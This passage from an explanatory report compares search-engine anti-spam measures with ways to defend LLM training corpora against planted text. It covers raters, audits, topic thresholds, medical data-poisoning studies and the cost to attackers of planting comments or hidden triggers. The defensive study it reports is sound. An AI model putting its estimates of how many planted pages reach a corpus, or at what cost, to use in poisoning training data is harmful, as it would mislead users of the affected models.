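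Finding the comments in the HTML may be easier than it sounds. Graf and colleagues found that 85.2 percent of pages with comments used the publishing software WordPress, so rules for WordPress alone could cover most cases, though site designs vary.

The team suggests giving less weight to pages with open comment forms. This would be hard to use for sabotage, because a stranger can't open a form on someone else's site, but it would count against every site that welcomes comments, including the history society's. The team also suggests flagging pages where new comments have appeared since the last crawl. That works if the developer then leaves out only the new comments, but if the developer drops the whole page, anyone who can comment on it can get it removed by posting one harmless comment.

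### Ignoring and penalizing in curation

Several steps in curating training data already resemble devaluation. Deduplication, for example, reduces 1,000 copies of a page to one, much as Google, according to Search Engine Journal, counts a link repeated on every page of a site as a single link. The publisher gains nothing from the extra copies and incurs no penalty on its other pages.

Common Crawl's limit on pages per domain also reduces the value of mass publishing without banning the publisher. The limit is less safe on wikis and forums, where an attacker could create enough junk pages to fill the site's allowance and crowd out good ones. Lowering a page's weight by mistake does less damage than removing it, because the page still contributes something, but a stranger who can get a page's weight lowered can still harm that page.

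Domain blocklists are penalties. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes the adult section of UT1, the University of Toulouse's blocklist, which has about 3.7 million entries. People and software both add to the list, and some entries cover entire sites that host users' posts, including social networks. A site can therefore be listed because of what its users publish.

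Blocking a domain is still reasonable when one owner controls everything on it. If someone sets up a site to publish 450 false pages about the bridge, deleting only the pages found so far leaves the rest in place and lets the owner keep trying. For a hacked newspaper or an open forum, removing only the planted text is fairer and preserves more of the corpus.

### Exclusion without notice

Google tells a site's owner about a manual action and shows which parts of the site it affects. The owner can fix the problem and ask for a review, which usually takes days or weeks. Someone who has just bought a site with a bad history can explain that in the request. Google sent no such notice for Penguin, but owners could at least see their traffic fall.

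Site owners usually can't tell when a page has been dropped from a training corpus, because visitors keep arriving and most developers don't publish a list of excluded pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, however, came with versions of C4 both with and without its word filter, so an owner could compare the two. The paper also recommends giving people a place to report problems.

The owner may not mind the exclusion anyway, and many publishers would welcome it. The exclusion harms the model's users, who may get the wrong engineer's name and can't know that a filter removed the right one. Developers can't rely on complaints to reveal this kind of attack, so they would have to look for it themselves. One way is to score each page with and without its comments. If a page passes only without them, the developer can keep the article and leave out the comments, without working out who posted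 them or why.

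## Human raters and stricter standards for high-stakes topics

Google's reviewers penalize individual sites. Google also relies on a much larger group, its quality raters, to judge the quality of its search results. Language model developers could use people in a similar way, although a training corpus has far too many pages for anyone to read.

### What Google's raters score

Google's overview of the programme, *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), lists about 16,000 raters, who together speak more than 80 languages. Outside companies employ them, and each rater has to pass a test on Google's handbook. Rijo's *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026) still gave the figure of 16,000 in October 2026. The latest edition of the handbook, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), is dated 11 September 2025 and has 182 pages. Google has published the full text since 2015, after several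 earlier editions leaked.

When Google considers a change to its ranking, it shows raters the results for a sample of perhaps a few hundred searches, with and without the change, and asks which they prefer and why. In other tasks, raters grade each page on two scales. Page Quality measures how well a page achieves its purpose, and a page with a harmful or deceptive purpose immediately gets the lowest grade. Needs Met measures how useful the page is for a particular search. An excellent page about Batman, a city in Turkey, fails on Needs Met if someone in California searches for "batman".

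Google combines the grades into a single score from 0 to 100, called information satisfaction. Rijo reports that Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, testified in 2023 that losing all of Wikipedia would lower the score by about half a point. A few hundred planted pages would therefore not visibly change the score.

Ratings mainly help Google's engineers decide which changes to make to Search. A rating does not change the rank of the rated page, and Google's reason is that people could never rate every page on the web. According to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, the company ran 719,326 search quality tests and 124,942 side-by-side comparisons in 2023, and made 4,781 changes to Search.

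Ratings still influence ranking indirectly, because Google uses them as training examples for ranking systems such as RankEmbed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to share some data with competitors, but not the raters' scores.

### Trust and "Your Money or Your Life"

Raters judge a page partly by four criteria, which Google abbreviates to E-E-A-T. Experience is the author's first-hand knowledge, such as having used the product under review. Expertise is skill or training, and authoritativeness is being known as a go-to source on the subject. Trust, the most important of the four, is how accurate, honest, safe and reliable the page is. A page that fails on trust gets a low grade however well it does on the others, and Google gives the example of a scam run by an expert scammer.

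Google sets higher standards for what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) topics. These are subjects on which content could significantly affect people's health, financial stability or safety, or the welfare of society. Some are dangerous in themselves, such as violent extremism. Others become dangerous if the information is wrong. The handbook gives examples across a range:

| Kind of content | Clearly YMYL | Possibly YMYL | Unlikely to be YMYL |
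|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Tsunami evacuation routes | Weather forecast | Music award winners |
| Advice | When to go to the emergency room | How often to replace a toothbrush | How often to wash jeans |
| News | Ongoing violence | A car accident | A local school basketball game |
| Shopping | Prescription drugs | Review of a type of car | Pencils |

In doubtful cases, raters ask whether a careful person would consult experts to prevent harm, and whether most people would be happy just to ask their friends. The boundaries change over time. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* shows that the September 2025 edition widened the category for society to explicitly include information about elections and voting.

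For clear YMYL (Your Money or Your Life) topics, raters check whether a page agrees with well-established expert consensus. They must also research the site's reputation for every Page Quality task, whatever the topic. They search for the site's name while excluding its own pages, and give independent sources more weight than the site's description of itself. This research gives raters a big advantage over a quality classifier, which has only the page's text.

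A rater might not catch an article that credits a bridge to the wrong engineer. Small sites often have no reputation to research, and Google tells raters to treat that as neither good nor bad. An attacker's new site would look much like an honest local history society's. The rater could look up the engineer elsewhere, but if 45 of the 50 pages about the bridge give the false name, a quick search would probably confirm it.

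### Labels from people and from models

Google asks raters to spend a few minutes examining a page's main content. At five minutes per page, a rater could examine about 100 pages a day. Google's 16,000 raters would need nearly eight working years to examine the 3.15 billion web documents in the *Olmo 3* mix once.

Labelling examples for a classifier is much more manageable. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model rated 460,000 pages, which 46 people could have done in 100 working days. Passing on what those people know is harder. If a rater marks down a well-written page because the company behind it has a record of fraud, a classifier that receives only the text can't learn the reason. It may even learn to score good writing lower. The developer would also need to give the classifier evidence about the site, such as its age and link score.

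A project on Arabic websites offers some evidence of how well a model can replace human raters. Researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute took 30,000 domains from 80 Common Crawl archives and assigned 3,000 to each of ten native speakers. The annotators used a sample of 20 articles to rate each domain as high, medium or low quality, or to mark it for removal for content such as pornography or hate. Expert linguists independently rated a tenth of each annotator's domains and flagged the work for revision if agreement fell below 90 percent. GPT-4o labeled sampled pages using the same categories, and the researchers converted the majority label for each domain into "accept" or "reject".

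In 2026, Common Crawl compared the two sets of judgements:

| Human grade | What GPT-4o did |
|---|---|
| High quality | Accepted 95.7% |
| Medium quality | Rejected 28.9% |
| Low quality | Rejected 23.4% |
| Discard | Rejected 93.6% |

GPT-4o was reliable at the extremes, but it rejected a slightly larger share of the domains that people had graded medium than of those graded low. Common Crawl wanted the domains as starting points for future crawls, so it preferred losing some good ones to keeping bad ones. It dropped every domain that GPT-4o had rejected or that people had graded low or discard, along with some that seemed unreachable. That left 19,001, and removing sites that no longer had Arabic content reduced the list to 18,200.

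The high agreement on good sites is little evidence that raters would catch planted text. The definition of high quality included accuracy, but the annotation took about four months. If each person read all 20 articles for every domain, they would have read about 700 articles per working day, leaving no time to check facts. People and GPT-4o would probably both accept a well-written site with a few false articles.

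### What a random audit can find

Developers could also have people audit a random sample of the pages that a filter keeps. Suppose 250 planted pages sit among a billion, and a rater would recognize any of them on sight. The chance that a sample of n pages contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)ⁿ

| Pages audited | Chance of including a planted page | Work at 100 pages a day |
|---|---|---|
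| 10,000 | 0.25% | 100 days for one person |
| 100,000 | 2.5% | 1,000 days |
| 1 million | 22% | 10,000 days |
| 12 million | 95% | 120,000 days |

All of Google's raters could finish the largest audit in about eight days, but they would find only about three planted pages. If they wrongly flagged 1 percent of the honest pages, those three would be among 120,000 false alarms. The estimate of three also assumes that raters recognize planted pages, which is optimistic. Most people would notice several hundred random tokens after a hidden trigger, but few would notice a wrong name in an otherwise accurate article.

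An audit that finds nothing is not very reassuring, either. If none of 10,000 sampled pages is planted, the developer can be 95 percent confident that planted pages make up less than about 0.03 percent of the corpus. In a corpus of a billion pages, there could still be nearly 300,000 planted pages.

Random audits are good at measuring common problems. If 2 percent of the kept pages are spam, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 200 of them and estimate the true rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. The developer should also sample the rejected pages, which takes little effort and can show whether the filter is discarding good articles because of the reader comments under them.

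People need software to narrow the search before they can find rare planted pages. Suppose a program picks out 100,000 pages on new sites with similar templates, and all 250 planted pages are among them. A random sample of 1,000 would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one, and one person could read the sample in ten days. A rater who found a planted page could investigate the site's owner and look for related sites.

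Common Crawl already publishes some data that could help with this. *Announcing GneissWeb Annotations* (2025) describes how Common Crawl used tools from IBM to add quality and topic labels to its pages. Users can also compare a site's link-based rank with the quality of its text. A site with few links but many high-scoring medical pages might belong to a specialist or to someone planting false advice. Software can't easily tell which, but a person who looks up the author often could.

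### Poisoned medical text

Medicine is the clearest case for applying stricter standards to training data, because even a small error can hurt someone. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) tested how little false text it takes to make a model's responses more harmful. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, an overview of medical uses of AI, adding medical misinformation amounting to 0.001 percent of the training data increased harmful responses to adversarial prompts by 4.8 percent. Scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same, so a developer who relied on them would not have noticed the problem.

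Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon whose team did the study, told NYU Langone that the vulnerability comes from models' heavy reliance on unverified training data. But the team's remedy checks the finished model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. If a model recommended an antibiotic for flu, the check could flag the answer because the graph contains no such relationship.

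The check caught 91.9 percent of the harmful answers, and about four in five of the answers it flagged were harmful. That makes the check useful to a hospital that can have a doctor look at each flagged answer. But it doesn't change the model, so anyone who runs the model without the check gets no protection.

Running the same check on a training corpus would be harder because false claims are likely to be much rarer there. If half the answers in the test were harmful, the figures would imply that the check also flagged roughly a fifth of the harmless ones. At that rate, in a corpus where one medical passage in 1,000 was false, it would flag more than 200 true passages for every false one. New findings would be especially likely to be wrongly flagged, because they might not be in the graph yet. A developer could use the flags to choose pages for a medical expert to read, but deleting everything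 flagged would remove a lot of accurate medical information.

### Topic thresholds in Dolma 3

Dolma 3 already has a mechanism that could support stricter rules for particular subjects. According to Graf and colleagues, a classifier called WebOrganizer assigns each page a topic, and the page then has to score above a quality threshold set for that topic. A developer could raise the threshold for health without changing the one for sport.

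Raising the threshold would probably improve safety less than expected, because the score does not measure accuracy. A higher threshold would remove clumsily written health pages, including patients' honest accounts of their illnesses, while a polished article recommending the wrong dose could still pass. For YMYL topics, Google requires raters to check accuracy and reputation as well as expect better writing.

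The topic labels are still useful for deciding which pages people should check. If health pages make up 5 percent of a billion-page corpus and all 250 planted pages are among them, an audit of 10,000 random health pages has about a 5 percent chance of including one. That chance is low, but it is 20 times higher than if the 10,000 pages were drawn from the whole corpus.

Checking sites is more promising than sampling pages. Common Crawl's labels let users list every site on which more than half of the high-quality pages are medical. Experts could review the largest of these sites and those with the most unusual claims. The developer could then give less weight to medical pages from sites that nobody has reviewed. This would disadvantage small clinics and patient groups. Reviewers would also still need to watch for comments and rented pages on the approved sites.

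### Should writing about AI count as high-stakes?

None of Google's named YMYL categories is about AI. Google's test questions are about people who might act on what they read, and an essay claiming that AI systems secretly resent their makers would rarely lead a reader to do anything dangerous. But Tice and colleagues' experiment showed that a language model can learn from such text how an AI is supposed to behave.

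Google's definition of YMYL already includes harm to people affected by someone who viewed the content. Extending that to people who use a model trained on the content is a fairly small step. A planted essay could affect users who have never seen it and cannot check where the model's behaviour came from, which is a good reason to give writing about AI extra scrutiny.

The evidence supports checking text about AI more than it supports removing it. Few outsiders could place as much text as Tice and colleagues added, and their stories about badly behaved AI had much less effect than those about well-behaved AI. Planting a hidden trigger takes far fewer pages, but those pages can be on any subject.

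The main objection is that stricter rules would suppress honest criticism. Journalists report AI failures, safety researchers describe how models might deceive people, and novelists imagine machines turning on their owners. A filter for descriptions of AI behaving badly would catch all three. A model trained on what was left might answer questions about the faults of similar systems less well. The company choosing the filter would also have a commercial interest in removing criticism of its own products.

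Google's standard for accuracy is also hard to apply to writing about AI. Medical experts agree on the symptoms of a heart attack, but experts disagree about how advanced AI systems will behave. A rater asked to mark down inaccurate predictions would often have little to rely on except personal opinion, which Google tells raters not to use. Google also notes that much content is controversial, one-sided or distasteful without being harmful under its rules, a principle that suits writing about AI well.

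The category could easily grow too broad. In May 2026, someone asked John Mueller of Google whether people were applying the YMYL label to entire fields, such as law. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Search Quality Raters Guidelines Not A Guide For Search Rankings*, he replied that he didn't know how most people defined it. An "AI" label would be at least as vague, since it could include product reviews, court reports and science fiction. Common Crawl's announcement lists medical, education, technology and science labels but none for AI, so a developer would probably have to build a new classifier and decide what it should cover.

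A reasonable compromise is to apply the high-stakes standard to where writing about AI came from, but not to its opinions. Raters could investigate hundreds of new sites publishing similar claims about AI under invented names, whether the claims are hostile or flattering. They would leave alone a harsh essay by an identifiable critic. A developer worried about the balance of the corpus could add accounts of AI behaving well, as Tice and colleagues did, without removing the criticism.

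The developer could also test the filter for bias. It could collect 500 critical and 500 favourable articles about AI, all genuine and of similar quality, and run them through the pipeline. If the filter removed 150 of the critical articles but only 50 of the favourable ones, it would be penalizing a point of view. Publishing the articles and both numbers would let outsiders repeat the test.

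## How well search engines' defences have worked

A defence against spam can succeed by catching most of it, by keeping users from seeing it, or by making it too expensive to produce. One kind of success doesn't guarantee another. A search engine could catch 99 percent of spam pages and still show people a lot of spam if the remaining 1 percent ranked first for popular queries. It could also keep users from seeing spam but leave it cheap to produce, and spammers would then keep trying.

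The share of spam that a search company catches is

caught / (caught + missed)

A search company knows how much spam it caught but can only estimate how much it missed. Outsiders can find spam in the results but can't count what the company kept out.

### Google's own figures

In its annual web spam reports, Google reported finding more than 25 billion spammy pages a day in 2019 (Google, 2020) and 40 billion a day in 2020 (Google, 2021). The next two reports gave only multiples. Google reported that SpamBrain, its detection system, identified nearly six times as many spam sites in 2021 as in 2020 (Google, 2022), and five times as many in 2022 as in 2021 (Google, 2023). Together, those multiples imply a roughly 30-fold increase in the number of spam sites identified over two years.

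A search engine can catch more spam simply because there is more of it, even if its defences haven't improved. Suppose the web has 100,000 spam sites and Google catches half of them. If the number of spam sites grows to 600,000 and Google still catches half, the number it catches and the number it misses both rise from 50,000 to 300,000.

Google's figures for what users see are more informative. It estimated that its automated systems helped keep more than 99 percent of visits from Search free of spam in 2020, and it gave the same figure for 2022. The 2021 report applied the figure to searches instead of visits, without explaining the difference. If the estimates are right, users' exposure to spam stayed low while the amount Google caught grew greatly. But Google could still report "more than 99 percent" if the spam-free share fell from 99.9 to 99.1 percent, which would mean nine times as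 many visits to spam.

An average over all visits is also a poor measure of the searches that spammers target. Many people search for a well-known site by name, which probably raises the average. A shopper looking for cheap handbags may have a much worse experience.

Google's best-known recent claim concerns low-quality content more broadly. *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) predicted that Google's March 2024 changes and its earlier efforts would together reduce "low-quality, unoriginal content in search results" by 40 percent. Google raised the figure to 45 percent in April, when the changes were complete. The March changes therefore account for only part of the reduction. Search Engine Land also pointed out that so many changes had overlapped that site owners would find it hard to tell which one had affected them.

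Google based the original prediction on its own evaluations. To check it, an outsider would need Google's sample of searches, its definition of low quality and its results from before the changes, none of which the announcement included.

### A year of product searches

The best independent test covers only one kind of search. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tracked 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils" on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They collected the top 20 results in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from late October until September 2023. They got Google's results through Startpage, a privacy service that passes searches on to Google. For comparison, they used ChatNoir, a research search engine that matches words in a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages.

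The team counted affiliate links, which earn a site a commission when a reader clicks and buys something. They also classified by hand the sites that appeared most often. They separated spam, meaning apparently generated product lists, from review farms, which mass-produce shallow reviews with some editorial content.

| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Spam among the most frequent sites | Review farms among the most frequent sites |
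|---|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 9% | 16% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% | 15% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% | 15% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% | 10% |

Only 2.35 percent of pages in the underlying collection had affiliate links, so all four search engines returned such pages far more often than chance would. Part of the reason is harmless, since people who search for the best headphones want reviews, and reviewers often use affiliate links. ChatNoir found fewer reviews than the others, which would lower its figure for affiliate links. But on the commercial search engines, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average and more repetitive text.

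Google made eleven substantial ranking changes during the study. Spam sites often disappeared from its results within two weeks of a change, and the number of links on the most heavily commercial pages fell. Between changes, affiliate pages gradually regained ground. Bevendorff and colleagues thought it most likely that search engines and spammers were repeatedly adjusting to each other, rather than either side winning.

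Despite the paper's title, Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the start. Bing started out worse but improved more, and the number of links on its most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70 percent between February and August 2023. However, the vocabulary of the results became steadily more repetitive on all the commercial search engines, which suggests the text wasn't improving.

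The study has limits. Product reviews attract more spam than most subjects, and the two researchers who classified the sites agreed only 76 percent of the time. They mostly disagreed about whether a site was a review farm or something better or worse. The study also ended before Google's 2024 changes, so it can't confirm or refute the 45 percent claim.

More recent measurements cover other kinds of content. He and Govindan, for example, found that machine-written sites ranked almost as high as others for how-to searches on Bing. This finding is a snapshot and doesn't show a trend, and machine-written sites are not necessarily spam.

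### What interventions did to counterfeit sales

Spammers want high rankings mainly because they bring in money. Wang, Der and colleagues (2014), in *Search + Seizure*, therefore measured how interventions affected sales. They studied spammers who used doorway pages, mostly on hacked sites, to send searchers to shops selling counterfeit luxury goods.

For eight months from November 2013, the team checked Google's top 100 results for each of 1,600 search terms every day. They found 27,008 doorway sites leading to 7,484 shops, and traced 58 percent of the spam results to 52 campaigns. In the five worst-affected product groups, doorways peaked at 31 to 42 percent of the top 100 results.

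The team estimated sales from the shops' order numbers, which ran in sequence. If a test order is number 1,200 and another a week later is number 1,270, customers have started about 70 orders in between. This is an upper limit on sales, because the shops assigned a number before the customer paid.

A shop's profit is roughly

visits × share of visitors who buy × profit per sale − costs

One shop that had left its traffic records public received 93,509 visits in July and August 2014, with about one order for every 151 visits. The team reported that a counterfeit handbag typically cost as little as $20 to make and sold for $250. At that margin, each visit would be worth up to $1.52, so a replacement domain costing a few dollars would pay for itself within several visits.

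Search companies can reduce visits by demoting the doorways. The strongest evidence comes from a campaign that Wang and colleagues called KEY, whose results fell sharply in mid-December 2013. Its orders soon slowed, and its shops stopped processing purchases. But the researchers couldn't tell whether Google had demoted the doorways, warnings had deterred customers or the campaign had stopped promoting them. Moving spam off the first page may not be enough. For most of March 2014, another campaign had almost no results in the top ten but hundreds in the top 100, and its orders held steady.

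Google also labelled some results with the warning "This site may be hacked". The label appeared on only 2.5 percent of the spam results, so the team could not tell how much it reduced sales when customers saw it. Google usually labelled a site's home page but not the inner pages that the spammers were using. People could still click through to labelled results. Where the team could measure the delay, Google took an average of 13 to 32 days to label a doorway.

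Brand owners instead used the courts to seize the shops' domains. When one seized a British Abercrombie shop's domain, new orders there dropped immediately. The campaign moved the shop to another domain within 24 hours, and its other shops in the sample were unaffected. During the study, the team saw 290 shops seized, or 3.9 percent of the total, though Wang and colleagues later added that their method would not find every seized domain. The operators redirected customers from 187 of these shops to new ones, on average within one or two weeks. Seizing a domain could cost 50 to 100 times as much as registering one.

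Wang, Savage and Voelker's *Juice* (2013), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, supports the same conclusion. They infiltrated a network of hacked sites used to manipulate search results. Compared with networks that sent email spam, it was small and its membership changed little, which suggested that its operators faced little pressure.

*Search + Seizure* concluded that demotion and seizure could both work but were too slow and covered too little. The team recommended acting against whole campaigns and built a classifier to find them. They labelled 491 pages by campaign and trained the classifier on the pages' HTML. It identified the right campaign out of 52 for 86.8 percent of the pages held back for testing. Developers of training corpora could try something similar, since Common Crawl keeps the HTML, but they would first need known examples of each campaign.

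### Why payments offer less leverage over seeding

Payment processing was another weakness for the counterfeiters. The team bought goods from 16 shops and found that their payments went through only three banks, two in China and one in South Korea. A shop can replace a domain in minutes, but replacing a bank is presumably much harder. If the banks refused to handle the shops' payments, thousands of doorways could keep ranking without earning anything. The team proposed this for further research but did not test it.

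Someone who plants text to change a model's beliefs may have no customer payments for a bank to block. A government that wants a model to repeat its account of a war pays for the pages in advance and gets influence in return, and the model's users don't pay the publisher. A company that plants praise for its product does receive payments, but they are for an ordinary product and can't easily be connected to the planted text.

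An advertising company could still stop paying a content farm, including one whose articles end up in training data. Sanctions can also make it harder for a state-backed network to pay for domains and hosting. But the network needs much less money than a shop takes in from its customers, and it can buy from many suppliers.

Defenders are left mainly with raising the attacker's costs:

cost per included text = cost per attempt / inclusion probability

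Suppose each attempt to post a comment costs a tenth of a cent. At Graf and colleagues' estimated inclusion rate, placing 250 comments takes about 186,000 attempts and costs about $186. A filter that halves the inclusion rate doubles the cost to about $372. That increase might ruin a business that makes a fraction of a cent per page, but a government could easily afford it.

### The 2026 updates

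Google's spam detection runs all the time, and Google announces a "spam update" when it makes a notable improvement. It released four in 2026. In November it also released a core update, which is a broad change to its main ranking systems and is not aimed specifically at spam. Most of the dates below come from Google's status dashboard and its entry for the *August 2026 spam update* (2026). The September duration comes from *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion* (Rijo, 2026), and the November dates come from *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026).

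| Update | Started | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| March spam update | 24 March | 19 hours 30 minutes |
| June spam update | 24 June | 2 days 1 hour |
| August spam update | 18 August | 2 days 16 hours |
| September spam update | 24 September | 13 days 16 hours |
| November core update | 10 November | 13 days 20 hours |

Google disclosed very little about what these updates did. According to PPC Land's *Google's third spam update of 2026 hits every language and region* (2026), it called the first three spam updates "normal" and did not say what any of them targeted. Google also published no figure for how much spam any of the three removed. It described the November update as "a regular update" meant to show more relevant and satisfying content from all types of sites.

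*Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), by the search consultancy GSQi, describes four unnamed sites that lost much of their search visibility. One copied its listings from Amazon, and another had lost its rankings for more than 200,000 queries. GSQi concluded that Google was targeting mass-produced pages, many of them written with AI. This is plausible, but GSQi looked for sites that had dropped and heard from others that had been hit. It did not count similar sites that kept their rankings.

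Taylor (2026), in *The Panda-Style Update Happened*, likened the November update to Panda and advised site owners to check folders and subdomains built from templates. Google's announcement of the update mentioned neither Panda nor templates.

Outside tracking companies could provide better evidence, but their record is mixed. PPC Land reported that the August 2025 spam update took almost 27 days, but that the tracking company SISTRIX found rankings moved less than on a typical day. A long update therefore does not necessarily have a large effect. Schwartz (2026), in *Google November 2026 Core Update Ranking Volatility*, noted that discussion of the core update was unusually muted, and suspected that this was because tracking tools were struggling to monitor Google at all.

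Even accurate tracking would show only that pages had moved in the rankings. In March 2026, a core update began three days after the spam update, and 79.5 percent of the pages in the top three positions changed places, though many of them were surely not spam. PPC Land also reported a visible failure, with fabricated company earnings stories still appearing in Google Finance 19 days after the June spam update ended. That is a single case in a separate Google product, so it is weak evidence about Search as a whole.

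### Victory, containment or a moving balance

Search engines' defences have not stopped spam for good. Counterfeiters kept making sales while Google demoted and labelled their pages, and spam returned to product searches after each round of updates. The number of updates also suggests that the earlier ones did not solve the problem. In August 2026, PPC Land cited a tracker that listed 26 spam updates since 2000, and Google released another that September.

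Google's figures suggest that its defences contain spam, which is growing quickly but reaches few users. This is probably true of search in general, since most people still find what they are looking for, and spam would make that hard if it filled the results. But the 99 percent figure depends on Google's own estimate.

For searches that make spammers money, the evidence better fits a shifting balance between spammers and search engines. Outsiders have also been best able to check this conclusion, because Bevendorff and colleagues watched spam sites leave the results and affiliate pages gradually return. Search companies can tolerate this balance as long as they keep responding. If an update removes a spam page after it has ranked for three weeks, the page has had only those three weeks to earn money.
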